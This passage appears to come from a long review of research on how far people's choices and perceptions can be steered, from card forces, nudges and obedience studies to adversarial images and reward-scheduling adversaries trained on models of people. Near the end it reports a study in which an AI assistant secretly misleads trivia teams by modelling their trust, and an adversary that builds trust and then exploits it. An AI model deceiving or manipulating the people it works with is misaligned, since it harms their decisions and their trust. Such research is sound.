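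Of 90 people who saw the performance live or on video, 16 chose that card, or 17.8 per cent. A random choice from 52 cards would produce it 1.9 per cent of the time. Pailhès and Kuhn call this a nine-fold increase. In absolute terms it is 16 percentage points, and more than four-fifths of people still chose another card. None of the 23 people who watched the same performer without the gestures chose it, but that group is too small to fix the baseline precisely. If the true rate without the gestures were 5 per cent, about three in ten groups of that size would contain nobody who chose the card. A separate study of 240 people found a similar success rate of 15.4 per cent, so the result does not look like a fluke.

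The gestures for "three" seem to account for most of the effect. Threes of any suit made up 38.9 per cent of choices, compared with 7.7 per cent expected by chance. Diamonds made up 33.3 per cent, which was not significantly above the expected 25 per cent. Most people noticed at least some of the gestures but did not connect them with their choice. One person who had chosen a three explained, "I always seem to count in 3s, and diamond because I hate jewellery". Only three of the 16 people who chose the three of diamonds said they knew why, and people who picked it felt as free as those who picked other cards.

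Other forces work much better. In one, the performer lays four cards in a row and asks someone to choose one. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* reports that 52 per cent of people took the third card from their left, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is partly because people tend to avoid the ends of a row. Jay Olson and colleagues (2015) studied a magician who asked people to pick a card as he flicked through a deck, keeping one card in view longer than the others. People chose that card 98 per cent of the time, and only 9 per cent noticed the influence.

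That is close to complete control without awareness. But the people had no reason to prefer one card to another, and they hardly saw the rest of the deck. Anyone who suspected a trick could have named a different card. Pailhès and Kuhn say that some forcing principles also work where people have stronger preferences, such as between holiday destinations, but this is still far from making someone choose an option she dislikes.

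### Defending a choice one did not make

A deceiver might also let someone choose and then change the result. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They sometimes had people hold the photograph and explain their choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected.

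People noticed the switch immediately in only 13 per cent of 354 trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting switches they mentioned later. Many gave reasons for preferring the face in their hand, sometimes citing a feature that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), shoppers sampled two jams or two teas, then tasted or smelled their favourite again after the experimenters had secretly swapped it for the other. They detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

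These experiments counted a switch as noticed only if people said something, and many may have noticed without saying so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which then swapped eight of their choices. People reported 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, the total share reported rose to 92.1 per cent. People's pupils also widened more after swaps they had not mentioned than after pictures they had chosen, which suggests that they had registered something odd. Nine of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

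This probably explains much of the original effect, but not all of it. Someone who learns about the trick can work out from memory which pictures were wrong, even if they did not notice at the time. Grassi and colleagues also made the swaps easier to notice by including more of them, giving people five seconds to look at each result, and not using sleight of hand to make a swap seem physically impossible. In their second experiment, which used faces as the original did, people did not report 26 per cent of the swaps either at the time or afterwards.

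Whether people miss the switch or just go along with it affects what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. It may matter less to a deceiver, who gains either way if people accept the wrong result and argue for it. In some experiments, people later preferred the option they had been tricked into defending. Warnings may not help much. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, where the switched choices were identifications of people, warned participants noticed the switches sooner but did not notice more of them.

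### Default settings and other nudges

A nudge changes the presentation of a choice but leaves the options and their prices much as they were. Examples include putting fruit at eye level, telling householders how much energy their neighbours use, and enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. People can usually see the nudge if they look for it, and can easily refuse it.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined the results of more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average standardised effect of 0.43. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who received an average nudge would outscore someone who received none about 62 per cent of the time. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and a small study can find a statistically significant effect only if the effect it measures is large. The published average can therefore be too high even if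 every researcher was honest.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They combined several methods of correcting for publication bias and gave the most weight to those that best predicted the results. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, which would reduce the 62 per cent to 51. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11.

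The title slightly overstates the result. In the main analysis, the data were about as compatible with a small average effect as with none, and in the analysis of the most precise estimates they favoured an effect by about three to one. Effects also varied a lot, so in nearly every category some nudges may work while others do nothing. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, likewise object to treating nudges as uniformly effective. For changes to the structure of a choice, such as default settings, the corrected estimate was 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, but the data were compatible with values from zero to nearly 0.5.

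Better evidence comes from trials that government teams recorded regardless of the result. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. In academic journals, the average nudge increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 26 per cent. In 126 trials by two nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points, from a baseline of about 17 per cent. The smaller figure was statistically reliable because the trials covered so many people, and it is probably closer to what an ordinary nudge achieves.

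Defaults can have a much larger effect when people tend to put off a decision. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of those hired under the new policy, 86 per cent participated, compared with 49 per cent of a similar group hired before it. Most estimates of default effects are lower. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.58 from 14 estimates, with an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults are powerful because they take effect when people do nothing, but for the same reason they cannot make anyone carry out an action.

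### Manipulative design and the law

Website designers can combine defaults with pressure and obstruction. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) offered about 2,000 Americans a dubious identity-protection service. Given a neutral choice, 11 per cent accepted. Mild pressure, such as recommending acceptance and offering no plain way to refuse, raised this to 26 per cent. More aggressive tactics, including making people click through several screens to refuse, raised it to 42 per cent. This increase of 31 percentage points is far larger than those achieved with hidden words or the timing of a question.

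People noticed the aggressive version, and many resented it. The mild version provoked much less anger, so a company that wanted to keep its customers might prefer it. In both versions people could still decline, and most did. These tactics work largely by making refusal tedious or confusing.

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some uses of such techniques since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A hidden brand name that shifts a few drink orders would be unlikely to meet that test. Subliminal messages appear to be weak, so the ban on deceptive techniques is likely to matter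 more.

### Obedience to orders

In experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram produced a much larger effect without hiding what he wanted people to do. He told 40 men that they were helping with research on learning and asked them to give another man an electric shock for each mistake, increasing the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

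Milgram later measured a baseline by letting 40 people choose the voltage themselves. Only one of them (2.5 per cent) went to 450 volts, compared with 65 per cent of those ordered to continue. These were separate experiments, but the gap is too large to put down to small differences between them. The orders made people far more likely to do something that most would consider wrong.

People could resist, though, and some circumstances made this much easier. Full obedience fell to 40 per cent when the victim was in the same room, to about 20 per cent when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and to 10 per cent when two apparent fellow participants refused to go on. The last result suggests that obedience was not a reflex, because a reflex would not depend on whether someone else had refused.

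The experimenter's words also affected whether people continued. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure, stopping people at 150 volts, and found that 70 per cent were ready to continue. He used Milgram's series of prompts, which began politely, then appealed to the needs of the experiment, and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on". None of the people who heard that last prompt continued. The participants seem to have responded to the purpose of the research and the experimenter's apparent expertise, and stopped when he denied that they had a choice.

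Milgram also deceived his participants about what they were doing, and not all of them believed him. In a later questionnaire, just over half said they had been fully convinced that the shocks were painful. Some of the others may have continued because they suspected that nobody was in danger.

### Hypnosis

The evidence on hypnosis is open to the same suspicion. In 1939 Lloyd Rowland reported that hypnotised people reached for a rattlesnake and threw acid at someone's face, with hidden glass preventing injury. If hypnosis caused this, a hypnotist could make people do things they would normally refuse.

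In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans repeated these tests and added a control group. They tested six people who were highly responsive to hypnosis and six who were not, and told the second six to pretend to be hypnotised. The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending. He told everyone to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare hands, and throw acid at an assistant. Five of the six hypnotised people and all six pretenders tried to do all three. Participants said afterwards that they had felt sure the experimenters would not let anyone come to harm.

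People who only pretended to be hypnotised did the same things, so the hypnotised people's actions are not evidence that hypnosis overcame their will. But the experiment doesn't prove that hypnosis has no effect of its own on obedience, because the pretenders did everything the hypnotist asked, and hypnosis could not have made people more compliant than that. Testing for such an effect would require an action that pretenders usually refuse, and experimenters would struggle to find one that is both convincing and ethical.

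Hypnosis does seem to involve more than acting. In 1968 Orne, Peter Sheehan and Evans told people under hypnosis that for the next two days they would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". When a secretary used the word outside the session, the hypnotised people responded more often than people who were pretending to be hypnotised, though far from every time. Suggestion can also affect how people read. People are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells out a different colour, and this delay is very hard to overcome by effort. Amir Raz and colleagues reduced it by telling highly suggestible people that the words would look like meaningless symbols. A later experiment found that the suggestion worked about as well without hypnosis.

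Hypnotised people often say that an arm rose by itself or that they could not bend it. Some of them probably do feel that they have lost control. But highly suggestible people are a minority, they usually cooperate with the hypnotist, and a simple arm movement is very different from a crime.

### Seizures set off by a screen

A flashing screen can cause a seizure that the viewer cannot prevent. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* flashed alternately red and blue about 12 times a second for several seconds. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures, though *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* refers more cautiously to seizures and other symptoms. About 4.6 million households were watching, so the broadcast affected roughly one household in 6,700 and a smaller share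 of individual viewers.

Rhythmic flashing can make large groups of cells in the visual part of the brain fire together, and in susceptible people that activity can spread into a seizure. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) lists flicker at 15 to 20 flashes a second and high-contrast stripes as the classic triggers, and says that susceptibility peaks between the ages of 7 and 19. According to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Estimates of the share of people whose brains respond abnormally to flashing lights range from 0.3 to 8 per cent, and many of these people never have a seizure.

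Most of the children affected by the cartoon broadcast had no reason to think they were at risk. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76 per cent of the cases were first seizures. One study of the incident, summarised in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, concluded that healthy young people may have a hidden sensitivity that a deep red flicker can reveal. But doctors had known for decades that flashing lights could cause seizures, so the broadcast mainly revealed who was vulnerable.

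Regulators have made such accidents less likely. Broadcasting guidelines now restrict flashes that occur more than three times a second or cover more than a quarter of the screen. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures attributed to television in Japan fell after the rules came in, but it also describes two children who had seizures caused by novelty pens. The rules work because the dangerous feature is simple enough to measure before a programme is broadcast.

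### From a bodily event to a chosen action

A seizure is compelled behaviour, but the designer of the flashes cannot use them to make someone sign a document or open a door. The flashes have no effect on the great majority of viewers. The closest thing to a directed action is a single movement towards the light, seen in a small group of people who already have epilepsy. *Reflex Epilepsy* reports that 10 per cent of people with television-induced seizures feel "drawn like a magnet" to the screen before the convulsion begins.

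In 1878 the American neurologist George Beard described lumbermen in Maine who leapt violently when startled and sometimes obeyed a sudden shout such as "strike" or "throw" before they could stop themselves. A century later, Marie-Hélène Saint-Hilaire and colleagues examined eight people with this behaviour. They concluded that it was a habit that had developed in the lumber camps, where men startled one another for fun, rather than a neurological disease. If Beard's reports are accurate, a shouted word could make a few people with a long history of such teasing perform the brief action it named.

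Nobody has documented a picture, sound or sentence that makes healthy people in general carry out a specified complex action. Some people have developed delusions while using chatbots, but these grew out of extended conversations and were not a reflex response to a particular message. A complex action is harder to trigger than a blink or a seizure because it has to fit the circumstances. Someone sending money to a stranger, for example, must open an app, enter the details and confirm the payment, and can stop at any step. But few researchers have looked for such a trigger, and ethics committees would forbid many of the experiments that might find one, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be after a thorough search.

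## Using a model of people to search for their weaknesses

Searching for people's weaknesses by experimenting on them is slow. Volunteers get tired, cost money and learn from earlier attempts, and ethics committees limit what researchers may do to them. A computer model of a person has none of these drawbacks, so researchers can search using the model and test only the results on people. Johnson-Laird and Savary found illusory inferences in roughly this way, using a program whose rules came from a psychological theory. More recent searches use neural networks, which learn their rules from data.

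### Fit, optimise and test

Researchers first fit a model to human data, such as the choices people made in an experiment. This stand-in model takes the place of people while a computer adjusts a picture, a sentence or a sequence of rewards until the model responds as the researchers want. The researchers then try the result on people. Transfer is the degree to which what worked on the model also works on them.

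Models of people are useful because there are often too many possibilities to test on real people. In one task that several teams have studied, people choose between two buttons 100 times, and the experimenter decides, for each button, which 25 of the 100 trials will carry a reward. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, calculate that there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to do this. No experiment could try more than a tiny fraction of them on people, but a computer can search for a good one by trying options on a model.

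The search may also find errors that only the model makes. If a network confuses dogs with birds because of a quirk that people don't share, a picture that exploits the quirk will fool the network but not people. Until someone tests what fooled a model on people, it is only weak evidence about their weaknesses.

### Pictures that fool networks and hurried people

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. An image classifier is typically a neural network that takes in a picture's brightness values and gives each category a probability. The network is a known formula, so a computer can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the probability of, say, "dog". The computer adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats the process, never changing any pixel's original value by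 more than a fixed amount. In a well-known case, a change too small to see made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

Nobody has a formula for the human brain, but pictures that fool several networks often fool another network that wasn't used to make them, so they might fool people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Then 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed brightness values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can notice changes of that size, but can normally still recognise the animal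 if they have time to look.

An alteration might cause mistakes just by making the picture worse. To control for this, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the amount of change the same but removes almost all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright pattern. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, and estimates that the upright pattern raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points.

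In a further test, neither of the answers people could choose was correct. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the computer had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the target category more than half the time. The alterations had therefore pushed people towards a particular answer, and had not just made the pictures harder to see.

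Elsayed and colleagues say that their typical pictures did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They offer two explanations. Given time, the brain may correct the error using its many connections from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which the networks lacked. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures that these networks could not find. If the second explanation is right, a better model of human vision should produce a larger effect.

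### A slight preference with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for an effect without the time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, for instance an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people said which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Neither version looks much like a cat or a truck, so the obvious content of the picture gives no reason to prefer one, and even a very weak influence from the alteration can show up in people's choices.

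When the computer changed each brightness value by no more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in question 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network not used to make the pictures chose that version 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaged over four sizes of change, up to 16 levels, people chose it about 6 percentage points more often than chance.

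The effect is small but hard to dismiss, since 389 people took part in this version of the experiment and the preference appeared in all four pairs of categories. People chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, so they were not just choosing the clearer one. But the preference amounted to only two extra choices in a hundred, when people had almost no other basis for choosing, which is far from changing what they see. Even with the largest of these changes, people shown a single altered picture still named its real contents correctly most of the time.

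A separate group of 50 people, shown images with changes of up to 32 levels and given no time limit, misidentified cats and dogs 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for a flipped control. So unlimited time does not remove the effect entirely, although Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large may have covered up useful parts of the animal.

Both teams suggest that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make him seem more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this. Networks learn what a cat looks like from huge collections of photographs with labels that people agree on almost perfectly. There is no such agreement about which faces look trustworthy, so a model of people would have to learn from their ratings of faces.

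### How far people and networks agree

In 2019 Zhou and Firestone reported that people can often work out which label a network will give to an adversarial picture, even a synthetic pattern that looks like nothing in particular. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those results and ran new experiments. Agreement between people and networks was low and varied a lot from picture to picture. Much of it came from a subset of pictures whose superficial features let people rule out some of the answers. Agreement also changed when the researchers changed the pictures or the answers on offer, and for some standard ways of making adversarial pictures it was no better than chance. Agreement was no higher for pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks.

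This criticism predates Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, which used more careful controls and subtler changes. But it partly applies to them, because they also made people choose between options the experimenters had picked. In their data, the correlation between how strongly a picture influenced people and how strongly it influenced a network was between 0.13 and 0.29, so knowing that a picture fools a network helps only a little in predicting whether it will sway a person.

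The type of network also mattered. People usually thought pictures made with a "self-attention" network, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other, looked more like the target than pictures made with an older "convolutional" network. Like people, self-attention networks rely more on shape and less on texture than convolutional networks do. Their changes also tended to follow the edges of objects. This fits the idea that the effect depends on how closely the stand-in resembles human vision.

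### Networks trained to resist small changes

The strongest evidence for that idea comes from networks that engineers have made harder to fool. During training, a computer keeps producing adversarial examples against the network, which is trained to classify them correctly. Small, meaningless changes have much less effect on these "robust" networks, so fooling one requires changing something that matters more for recognising the object.

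Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks as stand-ins for people to design changes to photographs. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose from nine categories, including dog, bird and crab. With the largest change in the main experiments, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random answers. With changes of the same overall size from an ordinary network, that rate stayed below 10 per cent.

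The study measured the size of a change to a picture by squaring the change in each value, adding the squares, and taking the square root. Each picture has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit on the total change was 30. A change of 30 spread evenly would move each value by 30 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.08, which is 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same measure. People generally ignore random changes of up to 30, so it mattered where the changes went.

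This supports the second explanation that Elsayed and colleagues offered. The ordinary networks had made people look safer than they were. The disruption changed little when the pictures were shown for between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on an extremely brief glimpse, though even 800 milliseconds is less time than most people spend on a picture that interests them. The model is still an imperfect stand-in for people, who needed about twice as much change to the pictures as another network of the same kind before they made as many errors.

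The people may not have been mistaken. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer other than the original category as an error, but if the computer has drawn feathers and a beak into a picture of a dog, "bird" may be a fair description of the result. In the 2018 experiment, people with unlimited time could still see the original animal, which is some evidence that the correct answer had not changed. An artist could make the same kind of change with a brush, but the newer result is surprising because the computer can alter so little of the picture and start from almost any photograph. When it started from ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, people chose the target category 55 per cent of the time.

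This took little computing power by the standards of 2023. Training a robust network took about eight days on four specialised processors, and producing a hundred pictures took less than five minutes on one. Better models of human vision may produce larger effects. But even a perfect version of this method would only change what a picture seems to show, and a viewer who suspected a trick could ask for another photograph.

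### Driving chosen brain cells

Researchers have used the same method to control brain activity in animals. They show an animal many pictures, record how its brain cells respond, and fit a network that predicts the responses. They then use the network to design pictures that should make chosen cells fire strongly, and show the animal those pictures. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review, calls these closed-loop experiments and says they are useful because they test whether a model can be used to produce brain responses as well as predict them.

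Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, did this in V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their data, reports that the recordings came from three macaques shown 640 pictures of objects on random backgrounds. The researchers built a separate model for each recording site. The pictures they designed looked like abstract patterns and pushed the chosen sites to higher activity than natural images did. They could also, to some extent, activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, though they describe the method as not yet perfect.

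Experiments on people use brain scanners, which measure the activity of whole regions instead of single cells. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* (2023) averaged models of eight people's brains and used the result to search 72,000 photographs for the 40 predicted to excite a given region most. It also generated new images to do the same. The brain activity these images produced matched the targets well. Choosing from existing photographs is a form of optimisation that takes little computation, and the selected pictures would not look doctored.

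In a 2024 study, Greta Tuckute and colleagues did a similar search with language. They scanned people reading 1,000 varied sentences, then fitted a model that used the language model GPT-2 to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to words and sentences. They used the model to find new sentences predicted to drive or suppress that activity, and the sentences did so in new participants. Surprising and slightly odd sentences tended to produce more activity than plain, predictable ones.

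Every sentence a person reads changes activity in their brain. The study showed that a model could predict the size of one such change and choose sentences accordingly. This sounds alarming when described as an AI selecting sentences to control activity in someone's brain.

### Why brain activity is not belief

A brain region's activity shows how hard the region is working, or how well an input matches what it responds to, whereas a belief has content, such as that the bank has closed or that the neighbour is a thief. Two sentences can produce equally strong responses in the language network even if one is true and the other false, and a sentence may produce a strong response because it is badly put together. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report that the network responds to sentences across different tasks (*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*). A strong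 response is therefore good evidence that someone is processing a sentence, but poor evidence that they agree with it.

Complete control over part of someone's visual system would not determine what she believes. It could change how a picture looks to her without changing her beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal after she has measured them and knows they are the same.

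Manipulators might be more interested in brain regions linked to emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes images designed to excite models of the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotional responses. These images might not excite a real amygdala, and any that did might only make someone briefly uneasy, as films have done for a century. To implant a particular belief this way, researchers would need a model that connects patterns of brain activity to what people believe, in enough detail to distinguish one belief from another. The belief would also have to last after the picture had gone.

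### An opponent trained on people's choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) studies a more direct target, behaviour, using a two-button task. On each of 100 trials, a person chooses the left or right option and sees a smiling face if that option carries a reward and a sad face if it doesn't. She never finds out whether the other option carried a reward. Before each choice, an adversary, which is a computer program, decides whether to put a reward on the left option, the right one, both or neither. It tries to make her choose a target option as often as possible, but it has to give each option exactly 25 rewards over the 100 trials, which leaves about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible reward schedules.

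The stand-in was a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. After each trial, it updated its summary with the person's last choice and the result, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers trained it on records of 484 people who had done the task with ordinary reward schedules. The training penalty on each trial was the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network had given to the person's actual choice, so a probability of 0.8 led to a penalty of 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 led to a penalty of 1.61. Reducing the total penalty makes the network's predictions more like people's choices.

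A simpler stand-in was available. In Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards, the learner keeps an estimate of what each option is worth and revises it after each choice:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

If the learner's estimate for an option is 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.2, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.6 and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.4. The learner usually chooses the option with the higher estimate, so a reward makes it more likely to repeat a choice. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) studied 101 people who pressed buttons for snacks, about a third of them with depression and a third with bipolar disorder. The healthy and depressed groups were instead less likely to repeat a choice right after it earned a snack. Basic Q-learning cannot reproduce this pattern with any settings,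 but a recurrent network learned it from the data and predicted people's choices better.

The researchers then trained the adversary against the stand-in. The adversary received the stand-in's summary of past events and the number of rewards it had already used, and earned a point each time the stand-in chose the target. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learned which allocations earned the most points. It then played against 157 new people, while the stand-in tracked what each person had probably learned.

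People chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if two equally rewarded options were equally attractive. Because the 50 per cent figure did not come from a control group, a general preference for one side of the screen could explain a little of the difference, but hardly all 20 percentage points. Against the model of people, the adversary reached 76.4 per cent, so about three-quarters of its advantage over 50 per cent carried over to real people.

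### Spending rewards where nobody sees them

The adversary could not increase the target's rewards, but it could affect which rewards people found. When someone seemed set on choosing the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other option, where they would probably never be seen. It placed the target's rewards on trials when the person was likely to choose it.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each option has a reward on 25 of 100 trials, and a person chooses the target with a probability of 90 per cent on half of the trials and 50 per cent on the rest. On average, she chooses the target 70 times and the other option 30 times. If the adversary places all the rewards for both options on the 90 per cent trials, she will find on average 22.5 of the target's rewards and only 2.5 of the other option's. The target therefore seems to give a reward 32 per cent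 of the time and the other option 8 per cent, although both had the same number of rewards.

Simulated games against the stand-in revealed other tactics. The adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target, then rewarded it only occasionally to save the rest for later. If the stand-in tried the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other option without success. The adversary learned to place a reward on the other option just after each failed try, when these players were unlikely to choose it again.

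A person who favours the target is choosing sensibly given the evidence she has seen, but the adversary has biased that evidence. This counts as manipulation because it exploits how she learns. It would largely fail if she could see what both options paid, or if someone told her that each had the same number of rewards. She also had little reason to investigate, since a smiling face was worth one cent.

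### Mistakes and misplaced trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested whether an adversary could make people press a key when they were trying not to. People saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press the space bar for the 90 per cent that were "go" shapes, but not for the rest, which were "no-go" shapes. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not the number of each kind, and it used one policy for everyone without seeing how they responded. It spread the "no-go" shapes through the session but put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

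People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is an increase of 23 per cent, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The experimenters also collected the data for the two conditions at different times instead of assigning people to them at random. Some of these errors resemble compelled behaviour, because a person presses the key despite trying to hold back. But the adversary made such slips only slightly more frequent, and could not choose when a particular person would make one.

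In the third task, the adversary played a ten-round trust game with a person. In each round, the person received 20 units of money and decided how much to invest with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled amount to give back. One version of the adversary learned to earn as much as possible for itself. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people had begun to trust it, and gave back nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a program that made random repayments.

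A second version got points for making both players' earnings equal, and it ended with a smaller gap between them than the random program did. If someone invested 10 units, for example, the adversary received 30 and could return about 10, leaving each of them with 20. The same method can therefore encourage cooperation if the program gets points for that outcome.

Confidence tricksters have long built trust and then abused it. The program learned this strategy from 232 people's games without being given a description of it, which suggests that such searches can recover real features of human behaviour. The result did not show that they can find features nobody knew about. Dezfouli and colleagues left the relationship between their adversaries' tactics and familiar cognitive biases for future research.

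An adversary can also exploit trust within a group. In 2025 Abed Kareem Musaffar and colleagues had teams of three people answer trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant used a model of how the team's trust in each member changed as answers turned out right or wrong to plan when to mislead the team. This harmed the teams' performance. Deciding which teammates to trust is closer to ordinary social life than pressing buttons for smiling faces. But trivia teams have good reason to rely on a partner who has been right before, and the questions mattered little to them.

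### The choice-engineering competition

The two-button task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched in 2019. They invited teams to influence people's choices using either mathematical models of choice or general psychological principles, and wanted to know whether the models would work better. Some entries fixed the whole reward schedule in advance, while others adapted it to each person's choices.

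Their simulations had already shown that schedules work better when they are designed for the right model. Adaptive schedules designed for Q-learners led simulated Q-learners to the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those designed for a different model of human choice. Among fixed schedules, one based on the wrong model did worse than the simple rule of putting the target's rewards first and the other option's rewards last. Dezfouli and colleagues found the same problem. Their adversary for people led Q-learners to the target 55.2 per cent of the time, and an adversary trained on Q-learners led the model of people there 58.1 per cent of the time.

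| Reward schedule | Tested on | Chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, target's rewards first | Simulated Q-learners | 55% |
| Fixed, optimised for Q-learning | Simulated Q-learners | 64% |
| Fixed, optimised for another model | Simulated Q-learners | 53% |
| Adaptive, optimised for Q-learning | Simulated Q-learners | 70% |
| Adaptive, optimised for another model | Simulated Q-learners | 52% |
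| Fixed, based on psychological principles | People | About 64% |
| Adaptive, trained on a stand-in (Dezfouli and colleagues) | People | 70% |
| Adaptive, based on a psychological idea (RaCaS) | People | 69.8% |

The last row comes from *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, who had worked with Oren Amsalem, a fellow doctoral student in neuroscience. The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people online, and according to the account, theirs did best. Colleagues who tried their early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. So the two designed a program that rewarded the target option in a regular pattern, with gaps that grew as the person became more committed, and made the pattern less predictable whenever they tried the other option. They called it Regularity as Carrot and Stick, or RaCaS.

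In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude that mathematical models were the most successful approach. This is hard to reconcile with a win for two people who followed a hunch. The conclusion may rest on the fixed schedules, where the RaCaS team's entry reached about 64 per cent and finished behind the winner, though not significantly. The RaCaS result is still a reason to doubt that fitted models have a large advantage in this task.

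The reason for RaCaS's success is also uncertain. Its designers think people find predictability rewarding in itself. But the program also controlled when people found rewards, so ordinary learning might explain the result without any special attraction to patterns. The designers say this still needs testing.

### What the 70 per cent figure shows

An adversary trained on a neural network and a program built on a psychological hunch had almost the same effect, possibly because both were close to the limit of what this task allows. The rules give each option 25 rewards, and people keep trying the less attractive option now and then, so no schedule can hide all of its rewards from them.

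That explanation is plausible but far from proven. The two results may be similar by coincidence, especially as nobody has calculated the highest rate that any schedule could achieve with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did better against its stand-in than against people, which may mean that training it on a more accurate stand-in would improve its results with people too. The RaCaS designers also expect that they could improve their program by adjusting it. And because both results come from the same task, they can't be used to establish a general limit on influence. The limit would be much higher in a task without the equal-rewards rule, since a program that always rewarded the target and never the other option would soon have nearly everyone choosing the target.

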